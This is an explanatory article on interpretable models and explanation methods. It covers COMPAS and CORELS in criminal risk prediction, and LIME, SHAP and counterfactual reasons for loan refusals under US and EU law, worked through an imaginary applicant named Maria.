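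The documentation may also be wrong. Rudin, Wang and Coker tested it on records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. They looked at the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal record before the current arrest. Little besides age should affect these people's scores, so the documented formula implies a straight-line fall as age rises, but the decline slows with age. In the reconstruction, each extra year lowers the general score (before the software converts it to the 1–10 scale) by 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

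The bend matters because ProPublica had accused COMPAS of racial bias, partly based on a regression that assumed a straight line for age. After subtracting the curve, Rudin and colleagues found that the scores do not necessarily depend on race. They can't be sure of this either, because they had none of the answers behind the subscales for education, work and drug use. They also found people with long criminal histories and low scores. Only equivant could settle whether the scores depend on race, and whether these low scores come from mistyped data or from COMPAS giving past crimes little weight.

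Secrecy also makes the score harder to use well. The COMPAS score doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to consider it separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the formula were published, they could see that it leaves out the seriousness of the charge.

### Age and previous convictions

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than people with no training. They recruited about 400 people on a crowd-work website and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, including their sex, age, charge and criminal history. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

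The median participant was right 62.8% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time on the same 1,000 defendants, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* COMPAS was not significantly more accurate than the participants' majority answer for each defendant. A logistic regression trained on the seven facts in the descriptions was right 66.6% of the time. A version that used only age and the number of previous convictions reached 67%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, call this two-fact model "nearly equivalent to COMPAS with its 137 features".

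None of these figures is impressive. About 48% of the defendants reoffended, so someone who predicted that no defendant would reoffend would have been right about 52% of the time.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of the 137 items measure what help a defendant needs and are not used to predict risk. This correction is fair, but it makes COMPAS look even simpler, which does not help the case for buying it. The company's stronger objection was that the study had no independent validation sample. The simple models were trained on defendants from Broward County, but equivant sells COMPAS across the country, and a formula that fits one county may do worse in another.

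Other critics thought the study was unfair to algorithms in general. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues pointed out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the algorithm beat individual people and that only groups of 20 matched it. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got similar results: 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression. But they suspected that the short descriptions and instant feedback had made the task unusually easy for people, so they varied the conditions.

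People then did much worse. When the task was to predict violent crime, which only 11% of defendants went on to commit, participants without feedback were right 60% of the time, compared with 89% for both COMPAS and the regression. Answering "no" every time would also have scored 89%. In another dataset, Lin and colleagues added ten facts to each description, such as employment and drinking. The half that participants ranked as riskiest included 58% of the people who later returned to prison. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by the LSI-R, a commercial checklist, and 80% when ranked by logistic regression.

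So formulas predict better than untrained people in realistic conditions, and a formula that people can read can do this too. The experiment also shows that two facts are not always enough, because the regression ranked people more accurately with the longer list.

### Three rules and a proof

A rule list is easier still to use than logistic regression, because it needs no arithmetic. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program called CORELS that finds the best possible list for a dataset. For Broward County it produced this one:

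1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

The last line is a default, so the list counts as having three rules. CORELS chooses the list with the lowest value of

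R = (share of training cases that the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

Here λ is a small penalty that keeps the list short. Angelino and colleagues set it to 0.005, so an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 of the 6,217 defendants.

The best list is hard to find because there are so many possible lists. CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". Since order matters, they make about 1.8 million different lists of three rules and 211 million of four. Older programs for building rules and decision trees pick the best-looking condition at each step and never go back, so nobody knows how far their results are from the best. CORELS also builds lists one rule at a time, but it discards whole groups of lists at once, a method called branch and bound.

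Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 33% of the cases wrong, which gives R = 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. The program now considers lists that begin with a pair of rules that already gets 34% of all cases wrong. Later rules apply only to people whom the first two did not cover, so they can't undo those errors. Every list that begins with this pair therefore has an R of at least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, which is worse than 0.345. The program can drop them all, including more than 14,000 lists of four rules, without examining any.

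Other bounds rule out more lists. A rule that covers less than 0.5% of the defendants can't reduce errors enough to offset its penalty, so no optimal list contains it. If two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, they cover the same people, and the program needs to extend only the better one. Some errors are also unavoidable, because when two defendants look identical in the data but only one was re-arrested, any list must get one of them wrong. Once no unfinished lists remain, the program has evaluated or ruled out every possible list, which proves that the best one it found is optimal. It usually finds that list within seconds and completes the proof within about ten minutes.

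The proof covers only the training data and only lists built from those 122 conditions. To see how well such lists predict for new people, Angelino and colleagues divided 6,907 defendants into ten groups. They trained CORELS on nine groups and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each group had been the test group once. The lists differed slightly between runs, for example in their age bands, and were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, if a medium or high score counts as predicting re-arrest. The difference amounts to three or four people in each test group of about 690, which chance could easily explain. Several black-box models, including random forests, were also not significantly more accurate than CORELS.

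The comparison somewhat favored CORELS. The black-box models ran on default settings and received age in the same coarse bands as CORELS instead of in exact years. The comparison also reduced COMPAS's ten levels to a yes or no, although a judge may well want to distinguish a 5 from a 10. The data record new charges, which depend on policing as well as on crime. Bao, Zhou and colleagues warn in *It's COMPASlicated* that researchers often use such datasets to show off an algorithm without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

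Readable rules did not remove the racial disparity that had made COMPAS notorious. Like COMPAS, the rule lists wrongly predicted re-arrest much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues offered CORELS race as an input in a separate run, and no optimal list used it. But Black defendants in the data were on average younger and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6), and the rules depend on age and prior offences. Unlike with COMPAS, people can see where the rule list's disparity comes from and argue about whether those inputs are fair.

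### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Rudin, who helped to develop CORELS, calls it a myth that interpretability *necessarily* reduces accuracy. She claims that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones on carefully prepared tables of meaningful features. She writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes decision that needs a complete black box.

She draws partly on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The researchers made larger gains by reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them. This is a reasonable objection to benchmarks like TabArena, which give every method the same finished table and so can't measure the gains from improving it.

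In a keynote in April 2026, which INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) summarises, Rudin explained why simple models do so well on problems like re-arrest. Her explanation relies on the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best model's error:

Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

The Rashomon set is named after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large, many different models predict about equally well, and some of them may be simple.

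Noise makes the Rashomon set larger. An outcome is noisy if people with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Suppose a flexible model detects a pattern that affects 5% of defendants, and a simple model misses it and makes the opposite prediction for all of them. If the outcome were certain, the simple model would be 5 percentage points less accurate. But if 60% of that group get re-arrested and 40% don't, the flexible model is right about 60% of them and the simple model is right about 40%. The simple model then loses 20% of 5%, or 1 percentage point, which puts it in the Rashomon set if the margin ε is 1 point. Noise also makes small patterns harder to learn, because a flexible model can fit coincidences in the training data and then do worse on new people.

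The arithmetic in this example holds for any dataset, but it doesn't prove that a simple model exists. A Rashomon set could be huge and contain only complicated models. Rudin argues that noise raises the proportion of good models among the simpler kinds, partly because people who see complex models fail on noisy data switch to simpler ones. Researchers have observed simple models matching black boxes in criminal justice, lending and health care, but only on the datasets they have tried. For Broward County, they have proved that no list built from those conditions has a lower R on the training data, but have only observed that the lists tie with random forests on new defendants.

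The amount of noise also depends on what the data include. Two defendants with the same age and prior offences may differ in whether they have a job. In Lin and colleagues' study, the longer descriptions improved the regression's ranking. Angelino and colleagues expect risk predictions to become more accurate as the justice system collects better data. Rudin's argument does not guarantee that the three-line rule would still match the accuracy of a black box with that data.

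As of 2026, she argues that where outcomes are uncertain, institutions have no justification for defaulting to a black box *when an interpretable model performs just as well*. That condition makes her position compatible with tabular foundation models leading on TabArena. She also wants model-training software to return all the good models instead of one. Her group has built software that lists the optimal and near-optimal decision trees for a dataset, so users can pick one that fits their knowledge of the field or their standard of fairness.

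### Images, and the work behind a simple model

The argument is weaker for images and text. A single pixel means nothing, so there is no short list of features from which to write rules. There is also often less noise, since people can usually tell from a photograph whether it shows a cat. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy. One of her examples in 2026 was a black box that predicts breast cancer years ahead from mammograms. Her team discovered that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, and built a much simpler model around that comparison. The simpler model performed nearly as well, which suggests that simplifying still reduced performance slightly.

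Even with tabular data, someone has to make the features meaningful. ProPublica's data had three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Angelino and colleagues split the youngest band into three; CORELS could not otherwise have produced a rule about men aged 18 to 20. A boosted-tree program given exact ages would have found its own cut-offs. In New York, the researchers had to combine free-text repair tickets, records of cables going back to the 1890s and data from a new programme of manhole inspections before any model could use them. Rudin adds that universities now train researchers more in deep learning than in interpretable methods, and that standard software offers little help with interpretable methods.

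It is not obvious who would pay for this work because, as Rudin points out, no company can charge for each use of a rule that a judge could memorise. She and her colleagues reply that academics have always been willing to build models for important uses like criminal justice, at no cost to the courts. This is plausible for predicting re-arrest, which many researchers study, but less so for helping a school district predict which pupils may fail.

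### Do people understand the simple models?

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It’s Just Not That Simple*, tested whether people actually understand readable models better. They avoided criminal justice on ethical grounds and chose two other public decisions. One was which Portuguese pupils should get extra tutoring because they were likely to fail, and the other was which houses near Seattle tax assessors should inspect because they were likely to be worth at least $645,000. In both cases, staff could deal with only a quarter of the pupils or houses. The researchers therefore measured precision in the top quarter, meaning the share of the flagged quarter that really did fail or was worth that much, as well as ordinary accuracy:

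| Model | Readable? | Pupils: accuracy | Pupils: precision in top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | No | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Decision tree | Yes | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The best black box and the best readable model were within 0.01 of each other on accuracy in both cases. But among the houses that assessors would visit, XGBoost was right about 85 times in 100 and the best readable model about 78. Models with nearly equal overall accuracy can therefore differ meaningfully on the cases that matter. A flexible model may also have more patterns to find in the housing data, because a house's features predict its price better than a defendant's record predicts re-arrest within two years.

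For the second part of the study, the researchers recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. Each participant used one black box and one readable model, in random order. The black box was a random forest, either with no explanation or with SHAP, a popular feature attribution method. The readable model was either a linear regression, shown as a formula, or a decision tree, shown as a diagram. For each model, participants had to predict its output for one pupil or house and name the model's most important feature overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

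On average, people did no better with the readable models on either task. School staff predicted outputs best for the random forest without SHAP, and property staff for the random forest with SHAP. The most important feature was easiest to find with the linear formula or SHAP and hardest with the decision tree, where many people chose the feature at the top, which was not always the most important. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra information confused people. Participants rated the readable models as more confusing, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference was statistically significant.

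These results are evidence against assuming that a model is understandable because its form is simple. But all participants, including those given the unexplained black box, saw a ranking of the features by their overall importance to the model. That ranking contains the answer to the second task, and people with no other information had less to distract them from it. Bell and colleagues also admit that some participants misunderstood that task and looked for the feature that mattered most in the individual case. Neither task involved finding a fault in a model, which people had been able to do with the readable rules that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk.

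## Refused loans: giving reasons for a credit decision

A bank that turns down a loan application usually has to tell the applicant why. Staff can read the reasons directly from a points-based score. If the bank uses a black-box model instead, someone has to produce the reasons afterwards, and different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

Take an imaginary applicant, Maria, who has high debts and once missed a payment. The bank's model puts her risk of default at 70%, and the bank refuses anyone above 35%. To keep the arithmetic short, the model uses only these two facts:

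| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 12% | 30% |
| High debt | 20% | 70% |

The bank refused Maria because she had both problems, and would have accepted her with either one alone. Anyone can read a table with four cells, but suppose the model were a black box, so that the bank could only feed it applications and look at the results. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations can all work under this restriction.

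### LIME: a straight line near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a complicated model may behave roughly like a simple linear one if you only look at cases close to Maria's. It works like this:

1. The program makes many copies of Maria's application and changes some of the facts in each copy at random.
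2. It runs the bank's model on every copy and records the estimated risk.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real application. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a handful of facts. The number that the linear model attaches to each fact is the explanation.

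With two yes-or-no facts, there are only four possible versions of the application. Suppose LIME produces each version equally often. It gives a weight of 1 to the real application, ½ to the two versions with one fact changed, and ¼ to the version with both changed. The best-fitting linear model, in percentage points, is then about

risk = −2 + 29 (if debt is high) + 39 (if there is a missed payment)

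LIME would therefore identify the missed payment as the main reason. But the formula gives Maria a risk of 66% instead of 70%, and it gives an applicant with neither problem a risk of −2%, which is impossible. A linear model adds the two effects separately, so it can't show that the combination was decisive.

The numbers also depend on σ. If all four versions have equal weight, debt gets 24 and the missed payment gets 34. If the more distant versions have almost no weight, the figures approach 40 and 50. The order stays the same here, but it could change in a model with more facts. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that random sampling adds more uncertainty.

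Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing this to the user. In Maria's case, it would be a useful warning to show that the linear model is off by 14 points for the applicant with neither problem.

LIME can still be useful to the people who build a model. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on test messages. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy figure did not reveal this. A rough explanation is good enough for developers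 because they can check the data, but Maria can't check anything, so she needs the explanation to be right.

### SHAP: dividing up the risk

LIME sets its weights by a rule of thumb. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method with a firmer basis, which uses Shapley values from game theory. Shapley values divide a group's winnings among players when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. In SHAP, the players are the facts about Maria, and the winnings are the difference between her risk and the average risk.

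The program starts with none of Maria's facts and reveals them one at a time, noting how much each one changes the estimated risk. Because the size of the change depends on the order, it averages over all possible orders. As a formula, the share of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every set S of facts other than i. v(S) is the estimated risk when the program is given only the facts in S. |S| is the number of facts in S, and the fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

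A model usually can't run on an incomplete application, so the program fills in the missing facts from a *reference group* of other people and averages the results. Suppose the reference group is the bank's last 1,000 applicants. Of these, 625 have neither high debt nor a missed payment, 175 have only high debt, 125 have only a missed payment and 75 have both.

- With neither of Maria's facts known, the estimate is the group's average risk, 20%.
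- With only her debt known, the program gives everyone high debt and leaves their payment records alone. The 200 people with a missed payment get 70% and the other 800 get 20%, so the average is 30%.
- With only her missed payment known, the 250 people with high debt get 70% and the other 750 get 30%, so the average is 40%.
- With both known, the estimate is Maria's own risk, 70%.

There are two possible orders, so each counts for half:

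| Order | Debt adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 30 − 20 = 10 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Missed payment first | 70 − 40 = 30 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The shares add up to 50 points, the difference between the average of 20% and Maria's 70%. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*. They also require that a missing fact gets a share of zero, and that a fact's share never falls if the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They show that, among methods that give each fact one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

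This makes SHAP look more objective than LIME, but the proof takes v(S) as given, and v(S) depends on the reference group. Suppose the bank instead compares Maria with applicants at a branch for people with poor credit. In this group 30% have both problems, 50% have only a missed payment, 20% have only high debt and nobody has neither. The same four steps now give 40%, 60%, 50% and 70%:

| Order | Debt adds | Missed payment adds |
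|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 60 − 40 = 20 | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| Missed payment first | 70 − 50 = 20 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

Compared with the new group, debt is the main reason Maria's risk is higher. Neither the model nor Maria has changed, but 80% of this group have missed a payment, so her missed payment does little to set her apart. Each ranking correctly explains why her risk is higher than that of the group used for comparison. If the bank sends her a ranking without naming the group, she doesn't know which comparison it explains. A bank could also choose the group that produces the reasons it prefers to give.

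Maria cannot learn from either ranking that she would have got the loan if she had had only one of her two problems. Having both adds more risk than the sum of what each adds alone, and SHAP splits this extra risk between them.

Real applications have more facts, and the number of sets grows quickly. With 23 facts, there are about 8.4 million sets to average over, so the usual software estimates the shares from a sample. Kernel SHAP, one of the methods Lundberg and Lee propose, fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, but with weights derived from the Shapley formula.

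### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that gets the loan

Maria may care more about what would get her the loan than about how the bank divides up her risk. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling her that directly. In their example, a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. A *counterfactual explanation* states which facts would have to be different, with everything else the same, to change the model's result.

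Maria has two such explanations. Her risk would be 30% with low debt or 20% without the missed payment, both under the bank's limit of 35%. The explanation about debt is more useful to her because she can pay off debt but can't undo a missed payment, even though SHAP ranked the missed payment higher with the bank's own applicants as the baseline.

A counterfactual also takes the limit into account. If the bank lowered the limit to 25%, paying off the debt would no longer be enough. Maria's SHAP shares would stay the same, because they explain only her risk score, and the bank's decision also depends on the limit.

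With many facts, a program has to search for the smallest change. Wachter and colleagues have it look for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f is the bank's model and y′ is the result the applicant wants. The first part penalises an altered application x′ for missing this result, and the second penalises it for being far from the real one. The program increases λ step by step until the model's result for x′ is close enough to y′.

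To put pounds, years and missed payments on a common scale, Wachter and colleagues calculate the distance d by dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies, measured as the median distance from the median. Suppose the applicant on £30,000 could also have got the loan by owing £4,000 less. If incomes typically lie £10,000 from the median and debts £2,000, the £15,000 pay rise has a distance of 1.5 and the repayment a distance of 2, so the program suggests the pay rise. In a group whose incomes typically lie only £5,000 from the median, the pay rise has a distance of 3, so the program suggests the repayment.

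So counterfactuals depend on a comparison group too. This matters less than it does with SHAP, because both counterfactuals are true of the model whichever group the program uses. The bank can verify them by running the altered applications, and it can give the applicant both. Wachter and colleagues think several counterfactuals will often be more helpful than the single closest one.

However, a true counterfactual can leave out factors that affect the model's predictions. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they then searched for changes to these inputs that would produce an average predicted grade. The first results included meaningless values for race, such as 0.3, when the data used only 0 for white and 1 for black. When they restricted race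 to those two values, the explanations for the two black students included changing their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The explanations for the three white students mentioned only the exam score, though they came from the same network. An applicant whose explanation doesn't mention race therefore can't conclude that race was irrelevant.

The advice can also fail in practice. The search treats facts as if they could change independently, but someone who takes a better-paid job with a new employer also goes back to zero years of service, which may make the model less likely to approve them. The bank may also have replaced the model by the time the applicant reapplies.

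### What FICO's judges rewarded

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, challenged researchers to build a model of credit risk that was both accurate and explainable. It supplied records of about 10,000 people who had applied for a line of credit secured on their home. Each record contained 23 facts, such as how long the person had held credit accounts and how recently they had fallen behind on payments. According to *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the paper on Duke University's entry, FICO wanted explanations of the whole model as well as of individual predictions.

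The Duke team built a readable model, although the challenge seemed suited to methods like LIME and SHAP. The model sorts the facts into ten groups, gives each group its own risk score, and combines the ten scores into a final one. An applicant can see which score was bad and which facts made it bad. The results below come from Rudin's *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* She was on the Duke team, so she was reporting on a contest she had competed in.

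| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best black box on accuracy (boosted trees) | 73% | – |
| Best black box on AUC (neural network) | – | 0.80 |
| Duke's readable model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| IBM's readable model, six questions | 71.8% | 0.62 |

Duke's lead over the black boxes is small enough to be chance, but the accuracy gap on these data was clearly close to zero. Other researchers have since reached just under 75% accuracy with a neural network on the same records, which would still put the gap at about one percentage point. Loan repayment, like re-arrest, is a noisy outcome, so a flexible model can add little accuracy.

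IBM won first prize with the least accurate model in the table. FICO said it scored the winner on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but did not see the model's prediction, and on how long that person needed to go through them. Duke received a separate recognition award, and a team from New York University was also among the winners. The judges preferred IBM's six short questions, but its model would get about 200 more applicants wrong out of 10,000 than Duke's, and its AUC is surprisingly low for a model with that accuracy. A bank lending its own money, or an applicant whom IBM's model wrongly rejected, might have judged differently.

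The Duke team also offered a type of explanation that would have suited Maria better than a ranking, a short rule that fits the applicant and has no exceptions in the data. To find one, the program checks which approved applicants each fact about the refused applicant rules out, then looks for the smallest set of facts that together rule out all of them. For Maria, "high debt" is not enough, because 175 approved applicants also have high debt. "Missed payment" is not enough either, because another 125 approved applicants have missed one. The rule has to be "high debt and a missed payment", the combination that LIME and SHAP did not show. It fits 75 applicants in the bank's data, all of whom were refused.

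### Refusal notices in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons for the refusal. Telling the applicant only that they fell short of a qualifying score is not enough. Lenders generally give up to four reasons, such as card balances that were too high relative to the credit limits.

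The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the regulation, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the duty to give reasons applies in full when they use complex algorithms, including black boxes. JD Supra, a legal news site, advised lenders at the time to understand their models well enough to give accurate reasons, and warned that buying a model from another company was no excuse. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), the bureau told lenders who use AI that they could not rely on its sample checklist of reasons if the reasons on it weren't the real ones.

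The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the 67 guidance documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's policy is to reissue guidance only where that is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. But the circulars only interpreted the law. The Act and Regulation B still require specific principal reasons, with no exception for complicated models. The withdrawal removed a clear warning to banks, but it didn't create a defence for a bank that can't explain its model.

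A SHAP ranking fits this rule quite well because the bank can turn the four largest shares into four reasons. It also resembles what lenders already do with traditional points scores. The official commentary on Regulation B lets them compare an applicant's points on each fact with the average among all applicants, or among those who only just passed. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent facts, the SHAP share is the same kind of comparison, since it equals the fact's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

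The commentary allows more than one reference group, and Maria's main reason changed with the group. With 23 facts and room for only four reasons, the choice of group could decide which reasons she sees. The order would hardly matter if there were only two facts, because the bank would list both. The ranking must also identify the facts that drove the model's output, so compliance depends on whether SHAP is faithful to that model.

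### The €10 phone contract

In the European Union, lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. It mentions an explanation of the individual decision only in its introductory text, which isn't binding. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues concluded that no binding right existed, which was one of their reasons for proposing that companies offer counterfactuals.

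An Austrian phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a bad risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Vienna court hearing the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the profile that led to the refusal. It asked the EU's highest court how much the firm had to reveal.

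On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated credit decision about them was made. The company must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from this duty.

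This ruling requires an explanation to be both faithful and legible. An account like the one CK received is not faithful, because it sounded reasonable but apparently did not describe how she was scored. The formula or a full list of the steps would not be legible, because few customers could follow it. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the firm to hand over the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a year of other people's scores to check them against. The judges did not require all of this. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer gets to see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian law that generally let trade secrets override the customer's right. On this reasoning, a European seller of a secret score like COMPAS could not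 simply refuse to explain it.

The judges came close to endorsing counterfactuals, though they didn't name them alongside SHAP or LIME, neither of which appears in the ruling. They wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, highlights the same option. The national court has to decide whether such an explanation is enough in a given case.

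A bare SHAP ranking would probably not be enough. From "Missed payment 30, debt 20", Maria could tell which data the bank used, but not what the numbers measure, whom the bank compared her with, or where its limit was. A letter could explain in a few sentences that the average applicant has a risk of 20%, that her missed payment and debts brought hers to 70%, and that the bank's limit is 35%. If the letter also included one of the counterfactuals, a court would have much less to object to. The letter would also help her contest the decision, which the judges treat as the main purpose of the right. If the missed payment was the bank's mistake, she would know what to challenge and that correcting it would get her the loan.

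### The AI Act and the new credit directive

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. At many banks, a loan officer looks at the model's output before deciding, and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover these cases too. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful, that person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

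It is unclear whether Maria could use Article 86 today. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its original starting date as 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed much of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the amendment moved the main chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment neither changed its wording nor gave it a later date, so on a literal reading the article has applied since August.

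But the postponed chapter includes the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 cannot apply before then. Maria could reply that credit scoring is already on the Act's list. The Act also exempts systems already in use before the postponed chapter takes effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If that exemption extends to Article 86, a bank that keeps its present model could avoid the duty even after 2027. Industry groups such as Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, are planning for the 2027 date.

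When Article 86 does apply, a SHAP ranking would provide only part of the required explanation. The ranking might count as the "main elements of the decision", at least if the loan officer simply followed the model. It doesn't describe the system's role, such as whether the officer could overrule the model or had information that the model lacked, so someone at the bank has to write that part.

Article 86 may not matter much for an ordinary consumer loan, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and a revised consumer credit directive now does. Member states must apply their national versions of the directive from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Under the text reproduced by Lawplayer, a consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness *involves* automated processing, so the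 right still applies if a loan officer signs off on the decision. The explanation has to cover the logic and risks of the processing, and a list of SHAP shares doesn't describe either. The explanation is one part of a right to human intervention, so Maria can also ask for a person at the bank to deal with her case.

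## Testing explanations on models whose rules are known

A bank that uses SHAP values to give reasons for refusing a loan can't tell from those values alone whether they are faithful to its model. Trying another explanation method may only give it a conflicting answer.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They counted explanations as disagreeing if the top features differed, if the features were in a different order, or if a feature raised the prediction in one explanation and lowered it in another. One interviewee had seen this last kind of disagreement over a bankruptcy in a loan refusal. Differences in the numbers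 didn't bother them, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. Besides LIME and Kernel SHAP, they used four methods based on *gradients*, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. One model was a neural network that reproduced COMPAS risk labels from seven facts about each defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts were closer to opposite than to identical for some defendants. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same position to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. With photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked large regions almost identically, but two of the gradient methods produced rankings of individual pixels that were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001.

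In another part of the study, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Their most common reasons for preferring one were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with their own intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition favours explanations that seem plausible over ones that are faithful to the model.

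Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of 14 practitioners (86%) either resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve them. The other two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

The study can't show which of the conflicting explanations were wrong, and sometimes none are. Maria's two SHAP rankings conflicted because each was calculated by comparing her with a different group. *GRANITE* (2026) describes two other causes of conflict: methods differ in how they handle effects that depend on several features together and how they treat correlated features.

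### Scoring explainers against an exact answer

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by using a model whose rule they know. They run the explanation method without giving it the rule, then compare the resulting explanation with the rule.

"The rule" here means what the model does, not what is true of the world. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the two. If a pneumonia model lowers the estimated risk for asthmatics, a faithful explanation has to show that, even though "asthma lowers your risk" would be terrible medical advice.

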